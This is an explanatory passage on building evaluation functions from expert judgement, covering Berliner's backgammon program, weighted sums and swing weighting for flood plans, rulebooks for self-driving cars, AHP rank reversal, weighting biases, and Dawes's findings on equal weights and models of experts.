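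Berliner's next idea was to choose the best move within each class and compare these moves by their estimated chances of winning. In one of his examples, running ahead with a single man gives a 48% chance and a more cautious play 57%. He considered the inputs to these estimates very crude, but the method put all the classes on one scale. The difficulty was now estimating the chances of winning in complicated positions.

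### Replacing steps with slopes

By 1979 Berliner had a more general fix for the blemish effect. In the previous section's chess example, the bonus for a king in the corner dropped from +0.4 to −0.4 at the start of the endgame, so the program rejected an exchange of knights that was otherwise worth 0.5.

Suppose instead that the king's bonus is 0.4 − 0.8e, where e is the share of the original material that has left the board. By the usual piece values, the two sides start with 78 points between them, not counting kings, and a pair of knights is worth 6. The exchange raises e by about 0.08 and lowers the bonus by about 0.06. The score now rises by 0.44, and the program makes the exchange.

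Berliner wrote the general form as:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

V is the score and each F is a function of the scenario's features. Each A is a constant in an ordinary weighted sum, but in Berliner's method it can be an "application coefficient", a quantity like e that changes slowly from move to move and adjusts how much a feature counts. He found that a field may have dozens of useful features but only about six such coefficients, such as the stage of the game or how easily the leading side can win. The exact shape of the slope didn't seem to matter much. If that holds elsewhere, interviewers need to ask experts only a few questions about context, and rough answers are enough.

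An A can also be a "frozen variable", which keeps the value it had before the program considered any action. This repairs the suicide construction from the previous section. If the function holds the duration of pain at 40 years for every option, dying removes the bonus of 100 for staying alive but not the penalty of 320, so living scores higher. The drawback is that the function doesn't account for real changes in duration, including those from a treatment that shortens the pain.

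BKG 8.0, which lacked these changes, won 56% of the points against the best commercial backgammon machine, and BKG 9.5, which had them, won 78%. In July 1979, BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1. The dice helped BKG, and Berliner thought Villa was clearly the better player. Berliner credits most of the improvement to the smoother function, because the later versions contained only 15% to 20% more information about backgammon. He doesn't report testing the new information in the old kind of function, so his attribution is an estimate.

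Programmers often create steps without noticing. Arthur Samuel's checkers program reduced wide-ranging features to two values in one version, and to three to seven in a later one. Berliner suspected that the resulting steps occasionally caused serious errors. Experts encourage such steps because thresholds are easy to teach. If a doctor says that a fever matters above 38°C, the interviewer should ask about 37.9°C and 38.1°C. If the doctor would treat both patients alike, the score should change gradually around 38°C. Real thresholds, such as legal limits, should stay.

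### Trying the features on new cases

An interviewer can test for a missing feature before anyone has set weights by asking the expert to compare two scenarios that have the same value on every feature. If the expert prefers one, no set of weights can reproduce that preference, because the function will always give both scenarios the same score. The interviewer can then ask what the difference is, add it to the list of features and look for another pair.

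The new cases should include unusual ones that an optimiser might produce. Familiar problems are less informative, especially if the builders have already used them to adjust the function. Berliner stopped tuning BKG on problems from books because many of the positions rarely arose in play and the printed answers were quite often wrong.

Instead he gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had had a real choice during their match. It chose Villa's move in 51 of them. In the other 29, Berliner judged the program's move clearly better once and clearly worse seven times. Only stronger players could have judged the remaining 21, which shows how quickly a builder can lack the expertise to check the function.

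### When experts disagree

Experts do not always agree more as they gain experience. *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge handbook of expertise* cites a finding that expert auditors' assessments differed more from one another than those of less experienced auditors. Some such disagreement is noise, since people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. It is therefore worth repeating a few cases before looking for deeper reasons for the disagreement.

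If two experts differ consistently, they may be reading a criterion differently. If a news summary must be "balanced", for example, one expert might check whether each side gets equal space, while the other checks whether the space matches the evidence. Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert panels, think persistent disagreement over a criterion often means that its definition is ambiguous or its rating scale is badly divided. They then revise the criterion and try again.

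Experts may also disagree about facts. Top backgammon players disagreed a great deal about correct moves in the 1970s, and computer simulations made it possible to settle some of those arguments. But if experts still disagree when they understand the criterion the same way, accept the same facts and can predict each other's verdicts, they probably differ in their values, and more interviews won't resolve that.

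A clearer definition can hide a difference in values. If the builders define balance as equal space, raters will agree much more often, because equal space is easy to check. But the builders have still overruled the expert who wanted space to match the evidence. The raters' agreement shows that the rule is clear, but they may apply it consistently while thinking it wrong.

Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable experts sometimes disagree deeply. They refer such cases to a larger group working under the same guidelines, and use a majority vote if that group cannot agree. This produces a usable label, but the label is the same whether the vote was six to four or unanimous. If the same four people lose every time, the function will leave out their view entirely.

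Averaging experts' weights can cancel out a feature that all of them consider important. Suppose five doctors give bluntness a weight of +4 when they assess how a colleague delivers bad news, and five others give it −4. The average is 0, so bluntness has no effect on the score.

A majority can have preferences that no evaluation function can reproduce, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. Suppose one expert ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An evaluation function that matched all three votes would have to score A higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

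Builders can avoid some of these losses by writing a separate function for each school of thought and comparing the results. If the functions all give the same action the highest score, the disagreement makes no practical difference. Otherwise, a person can decide, or whoever is responsible for the system can openly choose whose values it should follow.

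## Choosing the form of the function and setting the weights

Once experts have agreed on a list of features, they still have to decide how much good performance on one makes up for bad performance on another. They do this by choosing the form of the function, usually a weighted sum, and setting the weights.

### Adding up the criteria

A weighted sum has what decision analysts call the additive form:

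V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the scenario's level on the first criterion, and v₁ converts that level into a score from 0 (the worst level on the scale) to 1 (the best). The weight w₁ is the amount added to the total when the first criterion moves from its worst level to its best. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose emergency planners want a program to choose between flood plans. They care about how many people a plan moves to safety (0 to 10,000), what it costs (0 to 5 million) and how many hours it blocks the roads (0 to 48). The value function v for each of these measures is a straight line.

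| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | A's score | Plan B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People moved | 0.556 | 8,000 | 0.80 | 6,000 | 0.60 |
| Cost | 0.167 | 4 million | 0.20 | 1 million | 0.80 |
| Blocked roads | 0.278 | 24 hours | 0.50 | 12 hours | 0.75 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.617 | | 0.675 |

Plan B scores higher because it is cheaper and blocks the roads for half as long, although it moves 2,000 fewer people. With these weights, saving 1 million is worth as much as moving 600 people, and the function applies that rate whether a plan moves 500 people or 9,500.

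The additive form therefore needs a justification, and Smith and Dyer cite the standard one from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook. With three or more criteria, and under some technical assumptions, an additive function can represent an expert's preferences if and only if the criteria are "mutually preferentially independent", meaning that the expert's trade-offs within any group of criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, if the planners would pay 1 million to keep the roads open for six more hours, they should pay it however many people the plan moves.

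The importance of one factor may well depend on another. Blocked roads, for example, matter a great deal if most residents have stayed behind and need ambulances, and much less if nearly everyone has left. When factors interact like this, no fixed set of weights will reproduce the planners' preferences.

Sometimes a better list of criteria solves the problem. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer who wants a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about either once she has the other. She really wants somewhere to exercise, and if that criterion replaces the other two, the function can be additive again. The planners could try something similar by counting the hours that people still in the flood zone are cut off.

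In other cases the criteria have to be multiplied. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life multiplied by a score for their quality. A weighted sum would give credit for excellent health even if it lasted no time.

### Vetoes, minimums and priorities

A weighted sum also lets good scores make up for a terrible one. Doing nothing about the flood moves nobody, but it is free and blocks no roads, so it scores 0.444. A plan that moves 7,000 people, costs the full 5 million and blocks the roads for 48 hours scores only 0.389, so the program ranks it below doing nothing.

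The planners could prevent this with a veto, such as rejecting any plan that leaves a hospital under water, or with a minimum, such as rejecting any plan that moves fewer than 5,000 people. Both are easy to explain and check. But a minimum creates the kind of sudden step that caused trouble in Berliner's backgammon program, since a plan that moves 4,999 people is rejected however good it is otherwise. And if every plan is rejected, the program has no basis for choosing between them.

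A strict priority order avoids that last problem. The program compares plans on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break a tie. If the number of people moved comes first, A beats B. But a plan that moves 8,001 people, costs 5 million and blocks the roads for two days also beats A, because one extra person outweighs any added cost or disruption.

Engineers have used priority orders for self-driving cars, where many people think that no amount of comfort or speed should excuse a collision. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version developed at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives a trajectory 0 if it complies and a higher number the worse the violation. For a speed limit, the number might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed.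 For hitting a person, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body. No trajectory is ruled out completely, because a car with only bad options still has to take the least bad one.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other does, it violates some higher-priority rule less. For example, if a car is about to hit an obstacle and could avoid it by crossing a double line, it crosses, because the rule against collisions has higher priority than the rule about the line.

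Now suppose there is an oncoming car in the other lane. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that would be the self-driving car's fault above avoiding those that others cause. The self-driving car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Someone had to decide to give fault this priority, and the rulebook states that decision explicitly, so a regulator can see it.

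The order can be incomplete. If nobody has ranked keeping in lane against keeping clear of obstacles, a trajectory that does better on one and worse on the other may be neither better nor worse overall. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets the people who write the rules leave details to the engineers. The engineers must settle those details before the car can drive, which they can do by adding priorities or by combining rules of equal rank in a weighted sum.

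A weighted sum with extreme weights can act like a priority order. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing self-driving software, uses such weights to summarise how badly a car has driven. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. In the paper's four-rule example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others together. Shannon gave the king 200 points for the same reason. Such weights work as long as the function only records whether a car broke each rule. If it also measures how badly the car broke them, no finite weight is large enough, because violations of lower rules can always outweigh a sufficiently small violation of the top one.

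### Do rulebooks match people's choices?

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a rulebook against human judgement. They simulated several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios. They then showed pairs of videos of the same scenario to 65 experienced drivers, recruited online, who chose the more reasonable driving in each pair. The drivers gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, which the researchers combined into one verdict per pair. Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules and their priorities without seeing any of these data.

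The rulebook left 118 of the pairs undecided, mostly because the car came too close to a vehicle on its left in one video and on its right in the other, and the experts had not ranked these two violations against each other. On the remaining pairs, its results matched the drivers' combined verdict 78.9% of the time. The researchers then used a small decision tree, trained on the drivers' choices, to decide the 118 pairs. They also trained other models on the same 14 violation scores. Chang and colleagues later tested their own rulebook on the same data.

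| Method | Agreement with the combined verdict |
|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with the decision tree | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum fitted to the drivers' choices (logistic regression) | 79.1% |
| Random forest fitted to the drivers' choices | 82.3% |
| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook with thresholds fitted to the drivers' choices | 81.8% |
| Median individual driver | 84.1% |

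The rulebooks did well, agreeing with the drivers' combined verdict almost as often as individual drivers did. More surprisingly, a priority order and a weighted sum performed almost equally well, though they are built on opposite ideas about trade-offs. The averages hide some important differences. In one pair, the car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The rulebook and 29 of 34 drivers ranked hitting the vehicle as more reasonable, but the fitted weighted sum and the random forest gave the opposite ranking.

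In another comparison, strict priority ranked two videos the wrong way round. In one, the car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and in the other it passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. Staying on the correct side has higher priority in the rulebook, so the close pass ranked higher, but all 14 drivers who saw the pair disagreed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a high-priority rule when they fall below some threshold, which would bring back a limited trade-off between rules.

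The drivers were not experts on road safety, and it was sometimes hard to tell from the videos whether a collision had happened. So the figures measure how well expert-written rules match ordinary drivers' opinions. That is useful to know for a car that shares the road with those drivers, but it doesn't show whether the rules or the drivers are right when they differ.

Writing the priorities also takes a lot of work. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs, and the 19 rules in ScenicRules have more than 10^35 possible orders. Chang and colleagues therefore sorted the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and ranked the groups. When they let the order of the groups vary by scenario, agreement rose to about 86%. But they appear to have chosen each order using the same verdicts they scored it on, so the figure is weak evidence of how such a rulebook would do on new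 scenarios.

One of these adjustments is still informative. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the original rulebook favoured swerving away. Most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The rulebook had no feature for who was responsible, and changing the priorities only hid that omission. The exact definition of a rule mattered too. When the researchers checked whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, agreement fell by two percentage points, about twice what they had gained from fitting the thresholds.

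### Swing weighting

If the planners decide that a weighted sum is acceptable, perhaps with a veto or two, they need weights. Morton calls it meaningless to ask how important each criterion is, although this is the obvious way to get weights and people readily answer such questions. "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no answer until someone says how much money and how many lives.

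Swing weighting asks about definite amounts. For the flood plans, it goes like this:

1. The interviewer fixes the worst and best level of each criterion. These are 0 and 10,000 people moved, 5 million and nothing spent, and 48 and 0 hours of blocked roads.
2. The planners imagine a plan with the worst level on everything. It moves nobody, costs 5 million and blocks the roads for 48 hours.
3. They may improve one criterion from worst to best. They choose to move 10,000 people, and this swing gets 100 points.
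4. They say which swing they would choose next, and how much it is worth compared with the first. Clearing the roads gets 50 points and saving 5 million gets 30.
5. The interviewer divides each number by the total of 180. This gives the weights in the table above, 0.556 for people, 0.278 for roads and 0.167 for cost.

The interviewer should then check what the answers imply. Clear roads and zero cost are together worth 80 points, as much as moving 8,000 people. So the planners should be indifferent between doing nothing and moving 8,000 people at a cost of 5 million with the roads blocked for 48 hours. If they find this unacceptable, either the points are wrong or a weighted sum is the wrong form for the function.

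Another check is to ask the planners directly how many people a plan would have to move for that to be worth as much as saving the whole 5 million. Their points imply 3,000. An answer of 500 would mean they care far more about people, relative to money, than their points suggest.

The planners also need a curve v for each criterion, and it may not be a straight line. A common method is to ask for the point halfway in value. In one of Morton's examples, a house buyer values a fall in price from £220,000 to £180,000 as much as a further fall to £120,000, so £180,000 scores 0.5.

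Independence guarantees that an additive function exists, but Smith and Dyer show that the natural answers to this question can lead to the wrong additive function. They imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for how much the person can spend. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms of its three factors, so an additive function can rank lives correctly.

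If asked for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. The midpoint for the additive function is about 0.45, because the person would give up 40 of 50 years to go from 0.2 to 0.45 and the same 40 years to go from 0.45 to 1. An interviewer who uses 0.6 and adds up the scores may rank some lives in the wrong order. Analysts who ask about one criterion at a time assume that the strength of a preference on one criterion doesn't depend on the others. Smith and Dyer found that analysts often don't mention this assumption in published applications.

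### Why weights need ranges

Suppose every flood plan under discussion moves between 4,000 and 8,000 people. A programmer resets the scale for people to that range, to spread the scores out, but doesn't change the weights. Plan A's score for people rises from 0.8 to 1, and plan B's falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Plan A now has the higher overall score, 0.728 to 0.619.

The plans and the planners' preferences are the same, but the function now assigns 0.556 to moving 4,000 people, when that was the value of moving 10,000. Saving 1 million is therefore worth as much as moving only 240 people, down from 600. The weight has meaning only in relation to the two ends of the scale, so it can't be read on its own as a measure of how much people matter.

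The programmer could have avoided this by shrinking the weight in proportion to the range. The new range is 40% of the old one, so the swing is worth 40 points instead of 100. The weights become 0.333 for people, 0.25 for cost and 0.417 for roads, and plan B wins again, by 0.679 to 0.592.

Software often makes this mistake automatically by rescaling each feature to run from the lowest to the highest value in the current batch, so the same weights imply different trade-offs in every batch. An evaluation function that scores new scenarios should keep its scales fixed and wide enough to cover whatever values the optimiser may produce.

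### Comparing criteria in pairs

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, sets weights by comparing criteria two at a time. An expert says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). If people are twice as important as roads, roads twice as important as cost, and people four times as important as cost, the weights are 4/7 for people, 2/7 for roads and 1/7 for cost. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method calculates the weights that fit them best and measures their inconsistency. Experts can compare the options on each criterion in the same way.

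The main objection is that adding an option can reverse the order of two others. For example, suppose plans P and Q are compared on two equally weighted criteria. P is three times as good as Q on the first, and Q is two and a half times as good as P on the second. The original form of the method scales the scores on each criterion to add up to 1. P gets 0.75 and 0.286, an average of 0.518, and Q gets 0.25 and 0.714, an average of 0.482.

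Then someone submits an exact copy of P, so each criterion's scores are now divided by a total over three plans. P and its copy each average 0.325, and Q wins with 0.349. The cause is much the same as in the flood example. The copy added a high score to the total for P's best criterion and a low one to the total for Q's, so a point on P's best criterion became worth less, while the weights stayed equal.

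Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) reply in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* that the method also has an "ideal" mode, which preserves the ranking. This mode divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. P then beats Q by 0.70 to 0.67, with or without the copy. This answers the objection about copies, but a new plan that is far better than P on P's best criterion would change the divisor and could still put Q ahead of P.

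In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty also argued that rankings sometimes ought to change when new options alter how much the existing criteria matter, as with scarcity. A buyer may well value a rare design less after seeing ten more like it. But if rarity matters, it can be included as a feature in the evaluation function. A function that scores millions of scenarios should not rank two of them differently because a third is in the same batch.

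### How well people adjust their weights

In experiments, people mostly fail to adjust their weights when the range changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results using an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust as much as the additive form requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Participants adjusted better when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when participants stated the ratios directly.

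The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports a range sensitivity index of 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. So swing weighting removes much of the error, but a substantial part remains.

The remaining under-adjustment can be enough to change a decision. Monat imagines a buyer choosing between cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the price scale runs only from the cheapest car to the most expensive and the weights stay the same, the cheapest car wins easily, though it saves at most $200 and is the worst or joint worst on everything else. If the weights are adjusted as much as Fischer's participants adjusted theirs with swing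 weighting, it still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9 out of 10. With the full adjustment, it loses by 1.8 to 8.2.

People may have a sensible reason for not adjusting their weights to the options they are shown. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found that changing the set of options had almost no effect on the weights. They suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind, such as the usual range of rents, and see no reason to abandon it because of a few apartments on a list.

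Monat concludes that builders should set the ends of each scale at the worst and best levels that the expert considers realistic, then have the expert rate importance in the ordinary way. This suits evaluation functions, which need fixed scales anyway. Monat also doubts that swing weights belong with such scales, because they would account for the range twice, but that seems mistaken. In a weighted sum, each weight has to match the value of going from one end of its scale to the other, wherever the ends are. Asking the expert about that swing explicitly is safer than hoping that the expert and the builder have the same range in mind.

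Weights also depend on how finely the builders divide the criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that when an objective is split into more detailed parts, the parts together tend to get more weight than the objective got as a whole. Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), explain this by supposing that people start by giving everything equal weight and then adjust too little.

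The flood plans show how this could work. Suppose the planners' considered weights are the ones in the table, but the weights they give when asked are halfway between those and equal weights. With three criteria, equal weights are 0.333 each, and blocked roads end up with 0.306. If the interviewer lists main roads and side roads separately, equal weights are 0.25 each, and the two kinds of road end up with 0.389 between them. Whoever draws up the list of criteria can therefore shift the result without setting any weights, and may not realise it.

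The effect is less certain for any particular expert. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the earlier conclusions rested on averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. So a builder can't apply a standard discount to every split criterion. It is better to ask for the weights with the criterion whole and again with it split, and to settle any difference by asking about trade-offs between complete plans. If the planners can't settle it, the builder can run the function with both sets of weights and see whether the choice of plan changes. Often it won't change, because in many prediction tasks even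 equal weights do nearly as well as carefully fitted ones.

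## Fitting the function to scenarios that experts have labelled

An interviewer can ask the flood planners to judge a sample of plans instead of asking them for weights. A computer then finds the weights that best reproduce their judgements. The experts still choose the features, but they label only a few hundred scenarios, and the fitted function scores the rest.

Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people, and experts in particular, are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it, which is a reason to divide the work this way.

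### Three ways to fit the weights

When the labels are grades, the standard method is linear regression. The computer takes the difference between each grade and the function's score, squares it, and looks for the weights that make the total as small as possible:

error = (g₁ − V₁)² + (g₂ − V₂)² + … + (gₘ − Vₘ)²

Here g₁ is the expert's grade for the first scenario and V₁ is the function's score for it. If V is a weighted sum, fitting it means solving a set of linear equations, one for each weight, which a computer can do directly. Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 points counts as much as 16 errors of 1 point, so a few careless grades can change the weights a lot.

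Experts may find it easier to say which of two plans is better. The usual method for such comparisons is logistic regression, which Helou and colleagues used on their drivers' choices. It assumes that an expert tends to choose the scenario with the higher score, but less reliably when the scores are close:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the expert has a 50% chance of choosing each. The computer looks for the weights that make the expert's actual choices most probable.

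These weights don't have to add up to 1. Their overall size indicates how closely the expert's choices follow the function, with larger fitted weights meaning a closer match. With the flood weights from the previous section, plan B beats plan A by 0.058. If all the weights were ten times larger, the gap would be 0.58, and the planners would be expected to choose B 64% of the time. If the weights were a hundred times larger, that figure would be 99.7%.

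*Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* (Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, 2005) used a third method because its labels were ordered grades with no definite distances between them. Chess annotators mark positions with one of seven symbols, from "Black has a decisive advantage" through "even" to "White has a decisive advantage". Numbering these from 1 to 7 and running a regression would assume that a decisive advantage is exactly three times as far from even as a slight one.

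Kendall's tau uses only the order. It goes through every pair of scenarios and checks whether the function and the expert rank them the same way:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Gomboc and colleagues illustrate tau with 14 positions, which form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs. In one pair, the program scores the positions +0.6 and −0.1, so it rates the first as better for White. The human annotator thinks Black is winning the first and White is winning the second, so the pair is discordant. Of the 91 pairs, 51 are concordant, 25 are discordant, and 15 are tied on at least one of the two scales. Tau is (51 − 25) / 91 = 0.286, on a range from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement).

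Tau is harder to optimise than a squared error because it has no smooth slope to follow. It stays the same while a weight changes slightly, then jumps when two scenarios swap places in the ranking. Gomboc and colleagues moved each weight a little up and a little down, measured tau both times, and adjusted the weight accordingly.

### Models that outperform the experts they copy

Psychologists call this kind of fitting policy capturing, because the weights describe the policy that the expert seems to follow. They have mostly applied it to predictions, which can eventually be checked against the outcome. Dawes credits an early version to Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who proposed in 1923 to use linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind".

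The best-known result comes from a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Dawes describes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and predicted whether the patient had a neurosis or a psychosis. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's predictions, without using the actual diagnoses. For 26 of the 29, the weighted sum predicted the actual diagnoses better than the psychologist did.

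A copy can beat the original because people apply their policies unevenly. A psychologist may give a test score more weight in the morning than in the afternoon, while the fitted weights stay the same for every patient. The lens model, a standard way of analysing judgements, makes this exact:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

The expert's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the expert's judgements. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two sums. C stands for any valid knowledge the expert has that the weighted sums miss. The model of the expert applies the same weights every time and includes none of this extra knowledge, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

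If Rₑ is 0.6, G is 0.8 and Rₛ is 0.75, the model's accuracy is 0.48. The expert's accuracy is only 0.36 without extra knowledge, and the expert would need a C of about 0.23 to match the model. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports that C tends to be very low in studies of this kind.

### Equal weights

Consistency might be only part of the explanation, because the model could also preserve the expert's good sense about which features matter most. To test this, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the correct sign for each feature. They also put the features on a common scale and gave each the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes in five studies. The regression in the last column was fitted to actual outcomes and then used to predict new cases.

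| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

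Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both in every study. So the judges' sense of relative importance added little to the models' accuracy. The useful contribution of the judges, or of whoever set up the study, was to pick relevant features and know whether a higher value of each was good or bad. One of Dawes's examples uses only two features, subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they make love. According to *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), the difference was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones.

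Regression on outcomes clearly beat equal weights only in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients for each test score. The two studies of student grades had 9 students for each feature. Dawes estimates that regression starts to beat equal weights at about 15 to 20 cases per feature. With fewer, the fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample, so equal weights are safer.

Weights often matter so little because features tend to rise and fall together, or at least don't move in opposite directions. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8, even though their weights are reversed. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. But if X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the sums falls to zero, and they rank scenarios in unrelated ways.

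This last case is common when a system has to choose between good options. A flood plan that is bad on every criterion drops out immediately, and most of the remaining plans are strong on one criterion and weak on another, since moving more people costs more. The results on equal weights are therefore much stronger support for using them to predict outcomes for students or patients than for using them to choose between plans that an optimiser has already selected.

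Dawes also praises equal weights as a way to settle disputes. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman proposed weighting the three equally, ballistics experts rated the bullets, and the city accepted the bullet with the highest score. But the two risks turned out to be almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect gave about two-thirds of the total weight to one consideration.

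### How far the finding goes

Experienced professionals are harder for a model to outperform than students. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies and found that models of the judges did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the uncertainty interval for experts included zero. A model that only matches the experts is still a useful substitute for their labels, because it can label a million more scenarios at almost no cost.

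The features have to be in a form that suits a weighted sum. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models fitted to their predictions were right 72% of the time. This was the only published case Dawes knew of in which such models did not beat the experts. Goldberg then noticed that a few firms had extreme ratios, which can distort a weighted sum. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they were fitted to.

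Yu and Kuncel studied three samples totalling 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated the candidates on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each an overall rating. The overall ratings correlated 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 with how supervisors later judged the candidates' work. Adding up the psychologists' seven ratings gave correlations of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.22. Yu and Kuncel also drew 10,000 sets of random positive weights and applied each set to all the candidates in a sample. The weighted scores predicted the supervisors' judgments better than the psychologists' overall ratings did 77% of the time in one sample and every time in the other two.

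The psychologists may have noticed things that the seven ratings left out, such as a rare warning sign in someone's history. A weighted sum with no feature for that sign will miss it. Yu and Kuncel argue that such signs are too rare to help experts much on average, and that people tend to see them where there are none. That is reasonable for ordinary candidates, but an optimiser that searches for high scores may find the rare cases much more often than they occur naturally.

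More seriously, a model can only capture a policy that the expert has. Hillel Einhorn asked doctors to code features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rate how severe each case was. The severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but weights fitted to the survival times did predict survival from the same features. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, models of the doctors' ratings did no better than the ratings themselves. The doctors' knowledge was in the features, and fitting weights to their severity ratings would have lost it.

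### One expert's scores for backgammon moves

Tesauro and Sejnowski assembled 3,202 positions for their backgammon network, each with a dice roll and the legal moves. Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves from −100 for the worst to +100 for the best. He left most moves unscored because there were too many.

Tesauro and Sejnowski skipped unscored moves most of the time during training, and otherwise gave them a random score between −65 and +35. If they had always skipped these moves, the network would have had no examples of whole types of bad play. They chose a range that averaged −15 because they guessed that a move the expert hadn't scored was probably bad.

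The network had hidden units between the inputs and the score, so unlike a weighted sum, it could learn how features affect one another. Its inputs described the board and included a few features that took knowledge of backgammon to devise, such as the chance that the opponent could hit an exposed piece. To see which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed some of them and tested each version on 1,000 new positions and in games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems.

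| Version | Chose the expert's move | Beat Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 54.0% | 59% |
| Gammontool's features instead of the usual ones | 49.3% | 54% |
| No hidden units | 48.5% | 50% |
| No noise in the training | 49.9% | 45% |
| No expert features | 48.8% | 41% |

Removing the expert features reduced performance the most. Halving the number of training positions made hardly any difference, so more labels would not have made up for the missing features.

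The second row is itself a test of fitting. Gammontool's programmers had chosen its features and set their weights by hand. Tesauro and Sejnowski kept the features but trained a network to use them, and it won 54% of its games against the original. This suggests that fitting can improve on hand-set weights, but the margin of error was about three percentage points, and the network also had the raw board and hidden units to work with. Nobody knew how much effort had gone into Gammontool's weights, either.

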